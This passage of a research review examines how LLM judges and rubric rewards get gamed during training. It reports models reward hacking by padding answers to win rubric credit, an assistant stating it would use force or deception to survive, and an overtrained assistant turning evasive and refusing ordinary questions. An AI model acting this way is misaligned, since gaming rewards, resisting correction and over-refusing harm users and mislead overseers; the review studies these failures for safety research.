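Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and consider groups of outcomes with equal rewards, where one fact covers the whole group. They argue that the requirement stays just as large if an agent that can reach one outcome in a group can reach all of them. That condition seems plausible for nearly identical histories, but not for a group as broad as "nobody gets hurt". If an agent could almost always reach some outcome in a group, p would be close to 1 for that group and the bound would fall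 to a few bits. The size of the bound therefore depends on how far preferences generalize from one outcome to another, which Marklund and colleagues leave to future work to treat more fully.

The same paper also has a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However tight the limit on how much information a proxy can contain, some proxy within that limit improves on the starting point if the agent optimizes it only moderately. The result holds under a mild condition, roughly that some of the policies that look best without further information may turn out better than others. Marklund and colleagues model moderation as a penalty for moving away from the starting policies, and developers often use a similar penalty when training language models.

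### When a flawed proxy does little harm

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has made the most direct case for optimism. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that is unsure which of two reward functions is correct. One gives reward for every turn the robot spends in a square on the left, the other for every turn in a square on the right. If the robot considers the first slightly more probable, its best plan is to go left and stay there forever.

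Armstrong argues that both reward functions favor such a plan, though it looks like a typical failure of optimization. They favor it even before anyone knows which of them is more probable, because moving back and forth wastes turns. With even mild diminishing returns, where each further turn in a square is worth slightly less than the one before, the best plan keeps returning to both squares. Armstrong suggests that people fear extreme outcomes partly because the models they study are linear, while they know their own values have diminishing returns. For example, a world with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both.

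Armstrong gives four conditions under which people shouldn't unduly fear optimizing an uncertain goal. First, the system averages over the candidate reward functions instead of picking the most probable one. Second, the ideal function is among the candidates and doesn't get an unfairly low probability. Third, the candidates are on comparable scales. Fourth, the system takes any diminishing returns into account. Armstrong thinks the second is the hardest to ensure.

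A later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2021), uses an example similar to that of the three judges. Some of its attributes are disastrous when very negative, and each of these contributes −e^(−v) to utility, where v is the attribute's value. Suppose that one in a hundred candidate attributes is of this kind and nobody knows which. Averaging over the possibilities gives each candidate a term of −0.01e^(−v), the same term the second judge uses for y.

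Armstrong concludes that getting such proportions wrong tends to do little harm compared with missing an attribute or putting one in the wrong category. The first judge misses y, and the third miscategorizes it by treating harm that keeps growing as harm that levels off.

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) objected to an earlier version of Armstrong's view, arguing that a weight determines the rate at which an optimizer will trade one goal for another and doesn't reserve a share of resources for either. If a judge scored x + 0.01y, trading a unit of y for a unit of x would always raise the score. Training would end at (10, −10), just as if y had no weight.

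Armstrong replied in the comments that a small weight fails in this way only if true utility is roughly linear. If utility falls steeply when some key attribute is lost, and the system knows this, the losses will probably be limited. The objector agreed that further assumptions were needed, but preferred the assumption that candidate goals learned from the same evidence should largely agree. This would make it harder to satisfy most of them while badly failing the true one, though the objector doubted that it was quite enough.

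Either way, the judge has to get the shape of the loss roughly right. A commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that the rate of diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate can lead to a milder version of the same failure. In the two-attribute example, for instance, a judge that scored −e^(−x) + 0.01y, so that every unit of harm to y lowered the score by the same amount, would stop at y ≈ −4.6 with a utility of about −100. This is ten times worse than the second judge's result, but far better than the third's.

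### Rare but enormous errors

A judge might also weigh every attribute correctly on average but make random mistakes about particular answers. Suppose its score for an answer is the answer's true value plus an independent error, and training favors answers with very high scores. Whether those answers are good depends on how often very large errors occur.

Suppose first that value and error both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Extreme values become rare very quickly on such a curve. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that fewer than 1 percent of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. A score of 10 is therefore much likelier to come from moderately large amounts of both value and error than from a huge error alone. The chance that both are at least 5 is about ten billion times the chance of an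 error of at least 10. Answers that score 10 or more have an average score of about 10.2 and an average value of about 5.1, so selecting for high scores still works, although the average score is double the average value.

Now suppose that errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a large error falls slowly as its size increases. For example, let the chance of an error of at least e be 1/e³ for any e above 1. An error of at least 10 is then over 400,000 times as likely as a value of at least 5 together with an error of at least 5. Answers that score 10 or more have an average value of only about 0.3. Those that score 100 or more average about 0.03, hardly better than answers picked at random, so stricter selection has removed nearly all of the benefit.

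Independent errors can waste the benefit of optimization, but they don't make the chosen answers worse than average. A loss like the first judge's requires errors that are largest where the harm is greatest, as the third judge's are.

Checking a sample of answers may not reveal a heavy tail. In this example, one answer in a thousand gets a score that is too high by at least 10, and one in a million by at least 100. An auditor who checked 10,000 answers would almost certainly see some errors of at least 10 but probably none of at least 100. A training run that sampled sixteen answers to each of 20,000 questions, as Gunjal and colleagues' procedure does, would produce more than a million answers in four passes. These would probably include an error of at least 100, and the training algorithm would then make similar answers more likely.

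## What does a judge model read into words such as "helpful" and "harmless"?

A judge's score can protect an attribute only if the judge responds to it, and the word "harmless" alone isn't enough to tell which attributes a judge responds to. Researchers can find out by giving a judge a short, broad criterion and testing whether the judge responds to attributes that the criterion leaves out. They can also give several judges the same criterion and count how often they disagree.

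### Nine principles about humanity

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked whether one broad idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a list of specific prohibitions. They were concerned about assistants that express a wish for power or survival. One assistant, trained only to be helpful, said it would use force or deception to keep something essential to its survival.

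They began with the specific approach, choosing five traits and writing four principles against each. Three of the traits were stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, and the other two were a taste for risk and insistence on having an identity of its own. A judge model with 175 billion parameters used these principles to compare pairs of answers to almost 99,000 questions about the traits. They then trained a preference model of the same size on its judgments.

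The researchers then had the same judge compare the same pairs of answers under nine new principles about the good of humanity. Under one of them, the judge picks the response that someone "who deeply loves humanity" would prefer. Only the principles changed, so any difference between the two preference models comes from them.

The test used nine sets of about a thousand multiple-choice questions, each set probing one trait. A preference model passes a question if it scores the harmless answer higher than the risky one. The humanity principles did reasonably well on most traits, and on some they nearly matched the principles written for the purpose.

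They did worst on self-identity, getting about 60 percent right, where guessing would get 50. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is more weakly connected to the good of humanity. One of the specific principles for it asks which response best fits the philosopher Derek Parfit's views on identity, which hardly anyone would infer from "best for humanity". It also isn't obvious that an AI's talk about its identity harms anyone, so the low score doesn't clearly show that the judge missed something people care about.

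The broad principles also touched on the other traits. Several of the nine contrast the good of humanity with the AI's "own interests" or its desires, and applying that contrast to an answer that demands more power takes little inference.

The results on ordinary harm, such as toxic remarks or illegal advice, are better evidence that the judge supplied something the text left out, since none of the nine principles mentions such things. Kundu and colleagues used 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed on which was more harmless. A preference model trained on the nine principles and a broader set of questions picked the agreed answer more often than one trained on human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. However, that agreement makes these plain cases in Hart's sense, and the test would probably have excluded a pair of letters to the widower.

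The principles against the five traits did worse on the same pairs. Accuracy on ordinary harm fell as their preference models became large enough to recognize the traits, so naming some attributes may have led the models to give less weight to others. But even these principles didn't work as a closed list, since their preference model also fairly reliably penalized expressions of narcissism and psychopathy, which none of the twenty principles mentions.

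The humanity principles worked on most of the traits only when the preference model had 175 billion weights. Models with 52 billion or fewer detected ordinary harm fairly well but struggled with most of the traits. The judge and its verdicts were the same at every size, so the smaller models failed because they didn't learn the pattern in the verdicts, not because of a failure to interpret "humanity".

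### How the list came back

The traits appear in the training questions, not in the nine principles. For the broader set, the researchers had a language model extend the original list of five traits, kept the new ones that were distinct and relevant, and generated 97,706 questions, each aimed at one trait. One question is "Would you describe yourself as ambitious?" Two answers to it will often differ in how much ambition they express, so the judge can penalize ambition. Without questions that touched on ambition, any tendency of the judge to penalize it would hardly have affected training. Similarly, a preference model learns nothing about falls from a pair of answers that both ignore the fall.

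Example comparisons may also have helped the judge. It saw a fixed set of them before each question when it applied the specific principles, and Kundu and colleagues report that they repeated this procedure with the nine principles.

The result on ordinary harm is harder to attribute to the list of traits, because the training questions were mostly about the AI's own character. With the same nine principles, the preference model trained on the broader set of questions detected harm consistently better than the one trained on questions about the five traits.

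### Trained for too long

Kundu and colleagues also trained assistants against these preference models. One assistant's reward came only from the 97,706 comparisons under the humanity principles. It performed best after about 250 training steps and then became evasive. Before this training, when someone asked it to choose between immortality and limitless power, the assistant chose immortality. After 250 steps, it replied that it couldn't answer questions about preferences. After 500, it recommended talking to family, friends or mental health professionals and offered a list of support services.

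Crowdworkers found this assistant less and less helpful. By the end they also rated it lower on harmlessness, because the researchers had told them to penalize evasion when both replies were harmless. Yet its scores improved throughout on a separate model that predicts how harmful people will find a conversation. The two measures differ on whether a useless reply can count as fully harmless, the same gap in "harmless" that Bai and colleagues had encountered.

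"Good for humanity" didn't close this gap by itself, even though an assistant that answers nothing does humanity little good. The judge had compared only answers to questions about an AI's character, where a modest non-answer is often the best reply. The preference model probably learned to reward such replies and kept rewarding them when people asked for ordinary help. Kundu and colleagues blame the evasiveness on the lack of helpfulness data. When they added an equal number of human comparisons for helpfulness, the assistant stayed helpful and didn't become evasive.

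Both assistants also learned to stay neutral on nearly every set of questions about politics, ethics and personality, though no principle mentions neutrality. For example, they declined to give an opinion when asked whether they would say that their country should welcome immigrants. Some developers would want this neutrality and others wouldn't, so a judge that fills in what a criterion leaves out can also add traits that the criterion's writers never wanted.

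Kundu and colleagues see a potentially huge problem in leaving the interpretation of "good for humanity" to the AI system. They expect the interpretation to vary with culture, language and era, and they presume that it depends in some complex way on the model's pretraining text.

### A criterion with nothing in it

If a judge reads this much into a criterion, the written definition may matter less than its author thinks. Hu, Gao and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), using eleven qualities of text, such as fluency and informativeness. They described each quality in five ways. For fluency, the shortest description was only "whether the target is fluent", while a longer one listed misspellings, tense errors, repetition and other faults. The researchers then damaged 1,000 good texts in eighteen specific ways and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score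 them before and after.

GPT-3.5 behaved almost identically under all five descriptions, so it seems to have relied mainly on the name of the quality. The definition mattered mostly for unfamiliar names such as "non-hallucination". Human raters, by contrast, judged differently when the descriptions changed. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average score fell for some kinds of damage under the detailed definitions.

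| Damage to the text | Quality scored | Should the score fall? | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | Grammaticality | yes | 3.65 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | Non-contradiction | yes | 3.68 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | Fluency | no | 2.80 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | Simplicity | no | 2.54 |
| The same point made twice | Fluency | yes | 0.20 |
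| A missing sentence | Informativeness | yes | 0.11 |

The detailed definition of fluency mentions repetition, but repetition hardly affected the score (human raters tended to overlook it too). Factual conflicts, which the definition doesn't mention, lowered the score a great deal. Whether the definition named an attribute therefore didn't determine whether that attribute affected the score.

When Hu and colleagues left the criterion blank, the judge still gave lower scores for bad grammar and contradictions, which suggests that it applies a default standard whatever the wording. Telling it to use only the given criterion brought small and inconsistent improvements. GPT-4 was better at detecting flaws relevant to the criterion but worse at ignoring irrelevant ones.

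This is partly reassuring for the omission argument, since a judge like GPT-3.5 would penalize a false statement even if its criterion mentioned only fluency. But the judges' default standard had gaps, and adding the missing attribute to the definition didn't always fill them. These judges are also old by now, and they evaluated summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data. The tests didn't cover harmlessness or more subjective qualities such as interestingness.

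### Fifty-eight principles or fifteen

Llama-3-8B, a small judge from 2024, showed signs of a similar default. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had it choose between two answers under each of 185 principles and compared its choices with people's. In conversations from datasets about helpfulness, the judge's choice matched people's 58.6 percent of the time under the average principle. The match was 66.8 percent under "more helpful", 68.5 percent under a principle that asked only for "the better answer", and 65.6 percent under one about respect for cultures. The last figure is odd if the judge was applying the principle, but makes sense if it was mostly picking the answer it would have picked anyway.

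Kyrychenko and colleagues then compared a long constitution with a short one by training one small model with 58 principles from Anthropic's early constitution and another with 15 of those principles. For each of the 58 principles, a Llama-3-8B judge compared each trained model's answers to 300 test prompts with the starting model's answers. A win rate of 0.5 means no improvement.

| Principle | In the short constitution? | Win rate with 58 principles | Win rate with 15 |
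|---|---|---|---|
| Non-aggression | yes | 0.627 | 0.633 |
| Caution about medical advice | no | 0.620 | 0.633 |
| Few assumptions about the user | no | 0.603 | 0.643 |
| Respect for human rights | no | 0.343 | 0.307 |
| Humanity first | yes | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Ethical sensitivity | yes | 0.233 | 0.210 |

Removing a principle hardly changed how well the model followed it. With 300 prompts, chance moves a win rate by about 0.03, so most of the differences between the last two columns mean little. The model with the short constitution also resisted attempts to get around its safety training more often (0.68 versus 0.58) and made fewer needless refusals, but it did slightly worse on a test of misuse.

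Kyrychenko and colleagues chose the 15 principles with a statistical method that drops a principle when others lead to much the same choices, so the 15 could largely stand in for those removed. Nothing on the medicines checklist could stand in for the fall. The bottom rows of the table are less encouraging, because both constitutions included "humanity first" and the judge still preferred the untrained model on that principle in about three out of four comparisons. A model of this size may be too weak for this principle, as the smaller preference models in the 2023 experiment were for most traits.

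*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) separated the text's contribution from the judge's more directly. The judge had to decide whether an instruction to a robot was undesirable, such as an instruction to leave a kitchen with the stove on. In some runs, the prompt told the judge that its common sense of good and bad was reversed, but that it still had to obey its constitution strictly. Long, detailed constitutions held up better than short ones. The researchers conclude that short constitutions rely more on the underlying model being well-intended.

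We would expect this if the judge supplies most of the meaning of a short criterion. But a judge told to play a villain is an imperfect stand-in for a judge with a real blind spot, because it could presumably still identify the answers people would want.

### Five judges and one rule

Different judges might fill in the same words differently. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) open *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* with a case in which even a single model changed its answer. They told GPT-4 to obey Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm, and put it in charge of an elevator during a deadly epidemic. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in. It let them out after being told that some time had passed, because confining them longer now risked more harm than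 good. GPT-4 had counted both infection and confinement as harms, but the law doesn't state how to weigh them.

For their main experiment, He and colleagues took 56 principles that Anthropic had published for Claude in 2023 and turned each into a requirement on a single response. For instance, "Choose the response that most supports freedom" would become "Your response must support freedom". Five judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then decided whether responses in real conversations met each requirement. For 20 of the 56 requirements, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The figure was above 85 percent for two requirements, one that the response recognize a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and the other that it show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

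These figures are less bad than they sound. If five judges each approved two thirds of the responses, independently of one another, at least one judge would reject about 86 percent of them. A single unusually strict judge could have the same effect.

The form of the question probably matters too. The rule about humanity's benefit closely resembles one of the nine principles in the 2023 experiment, but there the judge only had to pick the better of two answers to a question about an AI's character. Here it might have to decide whether a corrected spreadsheet formula shows a desire solely for humanity's benefit. A strict judge would answer no and a lenient one yes, but they might still agree on every comparison that matters for training.

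He and colleagues also reworded some of the rules to reduce disagreement. They gave one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, twelve different instructions for interpreting a rule, adapted from the principles courts use to interpret statutes. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all twelve readings give the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly. The rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery had an average entropy of 0.265. When they changed the wording to "must not promote or condone", the entropy fell to 0.027. The new version is much easier to apply to responses that have nothing to do with torture, such as a spreadsheet formula, because they now comply.

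Another rule, that a response must minimize overall threats to humanity, started with an entropy of 0.413, the same as if one of the twelve had dissented in every conversation. Rewording the rule to be about prioritizing actions that reduce global risks brought the entropy down to 0.033. Entropy is low whether the readings agree that nearly all responses comply or that nearly none do. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen rewordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues point out that consistent verdicts may still differ from what the rule's author intended.

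Longer definitions hardly changed GPT-3.5's judgments, while changing a few words strongly affected those of this newer judge. This difference may be due to the kind of edit rather than to newer judges being more sensitive to definitions. The longer definitions explained the same quality in more detail, whereas changing "oppose" to "not condone" alters what a response has to do.

This experiment also has a counterpart to Fuller and Hart's dispute about purpose. He et al. told each judge to interpret the rules narrowly, by their text, or broadly, by their purpose. They kept the conversations in which the two instructions led to opposite verdicts and checked which verdict the judge gave without either instruction. All five judges leaned towards the broad reading on average, some more strongly than others. So by default they don't apply rules as Hart's formalist would.

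Most of the judges read a few rules narrowly instead. One of these requires the response to be ethical and moral, "avoiding toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm". The list of examples may have encouraged a narrower reading, as a list of items does in a rubric. But another rule that most judges read narrowly has no such list, so this is only a guess.

### Noise, or a choice between readings?

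The goal for He and colleagues is agreement among judges, and they found that telling all five to use the same interpretive strategy usually increased it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently. They see disagreement in 85 percent of conversations about humanity's benefit as a sign that reasonable people differ over the moral choice the rule leaves to the model.

Their interpretation fits some disagreements better than others. People hold different views about what benefits humanity, but a dispute over whether a spreadsheet formula shows the right desires isn't a moral one, and better wording can settle it without any loss. Counting disagreements doesn't distinguish moral disputes from disputes over wording. Agreement between models can also be misleading. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research in which models asked for "unbiased" answers consistently ignored differences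 between groups, although some plausible conceptions of fairness require taking those differences into account.

Longer instructions help only partly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish words with several meanings from words with one meaning but an unclear boundary. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a developer can specify which of these count. The judge still has to decide whether a particular remark is hurtful enough to be emotional harm. Their example of a detailed rubric, which OpenAI published for detecting political bias, relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" that people from different political traditions understand differently.

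If a judge settles on a single meaning of a word, it can again omit an attribute in the strict sense. Suppose the user who wants a one-star review of the plumber admits that the story is false. The transcript now shows everything relevant, and "less harmful" is broad enough to cover damage to a reputation. But a judge that takes "harmful" to mean physical harm would be indifferent between a draft that smears the plumber and one that declines to. Step 2 in the proof of Theorem 1 would then hold for the plumber's reputation, as it does for the fall on the medicines checklist, and nobody could detect the omission from the criterion's wording.

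A panel of judges that disagree offers some protection here. Suppose four judges count only physical harm and give each draft a probability of 0.5, while a fifth also counts harm to reputations and prefers the honest draft with probability 0.9. The average label is 0.58, and a preference model that fits it exactly will weakly prefer the honest draft, scoring it about 0.3 points higher.

An instruction that made all five judges use the narrow meaning would remove their disagreement and reduce the lead to zero. An instruction that made them use the broad meaning would also remove it, but the lead would rise to about 2.2 points if the other four then judged as the fifth does. Under either instruction, the judges would all give the same probability as each other, so a developer who checked only their agreement could not tell which instruction protected the plumber.

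## Does a single overall verdict hold up better under training than a list of criteria?

Judges that agree about ordinary answers can still go wrong once training begins, because training also reinforces answers that score high by mistake. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained small open models to raise a rubric score, then used other judges or criteria to check whether the answers had improved. In some of these experiments, they kept the criteria the same and changed only how they converted the judge's verdicts into a reward, which allows a fairly direct comparison of itemized and holistic scoring.

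### Credit for items the answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions that came with rubrics. They wanted to separate two reasons a rubric score can rise even though the answers haven't improved. The judge may credit items the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

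To measure the judge's errors, the researchers trained two models in each subject, one with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same items but played no part in the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the items that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

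With the weak judge, the share of apparent new progress that no panel member could see rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. The rise in medicine was about 25 points whether the model in training had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not prevent it. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend.

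The judges' most common error was to credit an item that required two things when the answer contained only one. They also credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted an answer because it was on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the other, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both.

Errors like these change how much the items in a rubric count. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an item's reward gain as the average score the judge gives to answers that meet the item, minus the average it gives to answers that don't. The item's real influence on the sum is its weight multiplied by this gain. For the yes-or-no verdicts of one small judge, the average gain was 0.71 with a standard deviation of about 0.37, so some items counted almost fully and others hardly at all. If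 an item's gain is zero, the attribute it names is in effect omitted, even though the rubric lists it.

When Fan and colleagues rescaled the judge's raw scores to give every item the same gain, the rankings got worse. The share of answer groups in the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on one dataset, partly because the rescaling also magnified the noise in items that the judge could barely assess.

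### Things to include and ways to go wrong

A better judge reduces these errors, but the rubric itself may still be incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical model they had trained under the stronger judge, comparing its answers to 500 questions with those of the same model before this reinforcement learning. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions when it graded the answers against the rubrics, but preferred the earlier model on 78.4 percent when it rated the answers without seeing the rubrics.

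The ratings without rubrics show what the trained model gained and lost:

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The panel's judges were given detailed instructions for these ratings, not just the question "Which answer is better?" The instructions named the five qualities, described what a low or high mark meant for each, and directed judges to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. This rule could have exaggerated the preference for the untrained model, which wrote much shorter answers. But few patients would dispute the rule, and all three judges separately found the same pattern of one gain and several losses.

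Mahmoud and colleagues trace the reversal to what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 rubric items and found that those rewarding the presence of something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms", carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Items that require the judge to check for errors or that forbid some kind of content carried only 8.6 percent. During training, the share of presence items that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share it met in the second group fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

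They think this imbalance is hard to avoid. A rubric writer can list the facts, warnings and formatting that a good answer should contain, but it is much harder to list all the ways an answer can be misleading, bloated, off the point, overconfident or subtly false. An experiment by Gunjal and colleagues fits this explanation. Their rubrics included "pitfall" items about likely mistakes, but the trained model scored 37.2 percent with or without them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing useful pitfall items requires anticipating how a model will fail, which a language model does poorly without human help.

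The easiest way to meet more presence items is to write more. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given question, answers that met more of these items contained more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was no higher, so the model apparently didn't become more careless.

This comes close to the exchange in the proof of Theorem 1. An answer can't both list everything and be concise, so conciseness competes with what the rubrics reward. Once a model had met every item on the medicines checklist, it had nothing to gain by dropping its advice about the fall. These rubrics, by contrast, were much harder to satisfy. The trained model still met only about 43 percent of them by weight, so adding another fact could always raise its score. Conciseness fell a long way but not to the bottom of the scale. Training limited answers to 2,000 tokens, applied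 a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, and stopped after five passes through the questions.

### The same criteria, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) reports the same reversal but attributes much of it to adding up item scores. In a weighted sum, an answer that misses the one decision that matters can make up the lost points on easy items. The researchers call this compensation, and it can happen even if the rubric lists everything that matters.

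The question about warfarin and ibuprofen illustrates both problems. If the checklist's sixth item, getting the fall checked, counts as essential, it has a weight of 1.0, as do stating the risk and advising against the combination. Suggesting a safer painkiller has a weight of 0.7, as does listing the two warning signs, and the explanation has a weight of 0.3. Answer A ignores the fall but meets every other criterion. Answer B deals with the fall but leaves out the warning signs and the explanation. Summing the weights gives each answer 3.7 of 4.7 points.

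The items can instead be scored in two groups, the three essential ones and the other three, with a group counting only if the answer meets all its items. Answer A then earns only the second group and scores 1.7/4.7, or 0.36. Answer B earns only the first and scores 3.0/4.7, or 0.64. B is now clearly ahead, although the wording of the items hasn't changed. Without the sixth item, grouping wouldn't help, because A would still meet everything on the list.

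Grouping also changes how much an easy item adds to the expected score. With the sum, raising the chance of naming two warning signs from 0 to 1 adds 0.7/4.7, or 0.15. With the groups, it adds the group's share, 0.36, times the chance that the answer meets the other two items. If those two chances are independent, the gain is 0.09 when each is 50 percent and 0.29 when each is 90 percent. Grouping therefore lowers the reward for meeting an easy item alone and raises it for meeting the item that completes a group.

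The researchers first tested the incentives without training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how much each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 0 to 100. The holistic judge in these tests read the whole checklist and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10.

| Edit to the answer | Itemized sum | Same items in groups | One holistic score |
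|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the itemized sum, a model could delete the most important sentence, add a medical term and still get a higher score. The second row matters most for whether a criterion acts as a closed list. No item forbade the needless test, and the itemized sum didn't penalize it, but the holistic score fell by 4.5 points. A judge given a checklist can therefore still penalize something the checklist leaves out. But in the third row, the holistic judge took off only 1.2 points for removing the key advice, about as much as a harmless rephrasing added.

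### How much of the loss does holistic scoring recover?

The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model three times under each reward. They measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Coverage is the score on each conversation's detailed rubric, which resembles what the training rewarded. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and the training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which wasn't the training judge, scored both.

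| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Itemized sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Same items in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One holistic score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |

Itemized training lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Replacing the sum of the itemized scores with one holistic score reduced that loss by 10.7 points, or about 38 percent. The model was still 17.4 points worse than before training, and its answers were more than three times as long. With an 8-billion-parameter model, holistic scoring helped more, reducing a 33-point loss by about 55 percent.

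One user in the test set wrote only "My baby has a fever." The model trained on the itemized sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for this conversation. One was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

Length alone doesn't explain the damage. When the researchers halved the limit on answer length during itemized training, answers became 42 percent shorter, but appropriateness rose only to 27.1. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved appropriateness, at 49.3, but coverage was then barely better than the untrained model's. In a repeat of the itemized training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

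Most of the 10.7-point benefit of holistic scoring in this experiment may come from no longer letting easy items make up for hard ones. Grouping recovered 8.9 points with the same words. A grouped checklist is as closed as an itemized one, because its score depends only on verdicts about listed items. A holistic judge can also notice things that aren't on the list, which might explain the remaining 1.8 points, but that difference is smaller than the variation among the three grouped runs.

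The researchers also added one fixed item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address what the person asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the itemized sum and from 36.7 to 44.1 under holistic scoring. If the holistic judge had already weighted these qualities properly, adding the item should have changed little. The researchers caution that the new item covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. Even so, the result supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation as well as the one about addition. Adding the item alone recovered 29 percent of the loss, switching to holistic scoring alone recovered 38 percent, and doing both recovered 64 percent.

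The estimate of the remaining damage also depends on which model is the judge. GPT-5.6-luna's scores were much lower overall, but they also showed that holistic scoring had recovered about 37 percent of the loss. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the figure was 98 percent. A developer relying on that judge would have concluded that holistic scoring had solved the problem.

Results outside medicine were mixed. On a common set of four general criteria, itemized training lowered appropriateness by 7.1 points in dialogue, and holistic scoring recovered about three quarters of that. In science, the loss was 11.2 points, and three holistic runs recovered 3.2, 1.8 and 0.5 points. In creative and practical writing, itemized training raised appropriateness by 16.0 points, and the researchers don't know why.

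The science rubrics contained fewer items, and these required substantive work, such as deriving a threshold energy from a particular equation. Naming the right term usually earned nothing, so holistic scoring had little easy credit to remove. The researchers suggest that a judge struggles to weigh such requirements when it reads them all together. Their method, ProRubric, rewrites the criteria as two to five paragraphs, each describing what a good answer achieves and what would make it fail. It did better in science, recovering 7.5 points. In medicine, it reached 36.8, practically the same as one holistic score.

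### Training with no list at all

All the holistic judges in that experiment could still see the checklist, so the results don't show what happens when a model trains against a bare criterion such as "more helpful".

As a baseline for their rubric methods, Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with a judge that rated "overall quality" without seeing a rubric. That model scored 23.9 percent on HealthBench. A model trained with a judge that read a rubric written for the question and then gave one overall score reached 35.9 percent. A model trained with a judge that compared each answer with a reference answer, but had no rubric, scored 31.7 percent.

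The list seems to help weak judges most. In another set of runs, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the bare instruction led to a score of 25.3 percent and the rubric to 27.9 percent. With a much smaller judge, the scores were 22.0 and 26.7 percent. Gunjal and colleagues also compared a single overall score based on the rubric with a weighted sum of scores for each criterion. The single score gave the strongest results overall. The sum is easier to interpret, but they found its fixed weights hard to tune.

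These results are weaker evidence against the bare criterion than they look. The HealthBench score measures what *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls coverage, which rose in that paper while appropriateness collapsed. Part of the rubric's 12-point lead could reflect answers with longer lists of expected facts. Gunjal and colleagues tested the bare-criterion model only on HealthBench's rubrics and a multiple-choice science exam, and neither would show whether its answers had become less relevant or harder to use. Their training run without a list therefore doesn't settle whether leaving out the list protects the attributes a list would omit.

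Evidence from older methods suggests that a single overall verdict doesn't hold up better, at least not for long. The assistant that Kundu and colleagues trained only on broad principles about humanity turned evasive after about 250 steps. Learned reward models, such as the preference model in *Constitutional AI*, also score answers without itemizing criteria. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained against such models and tracked the answers' quality with a separate "gold" measure. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recount in *Rubric Dropout* that the gold measure rose, peaked and then declined as optimization continued. Averaging several reward models reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

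### Random subsets and panels of judges

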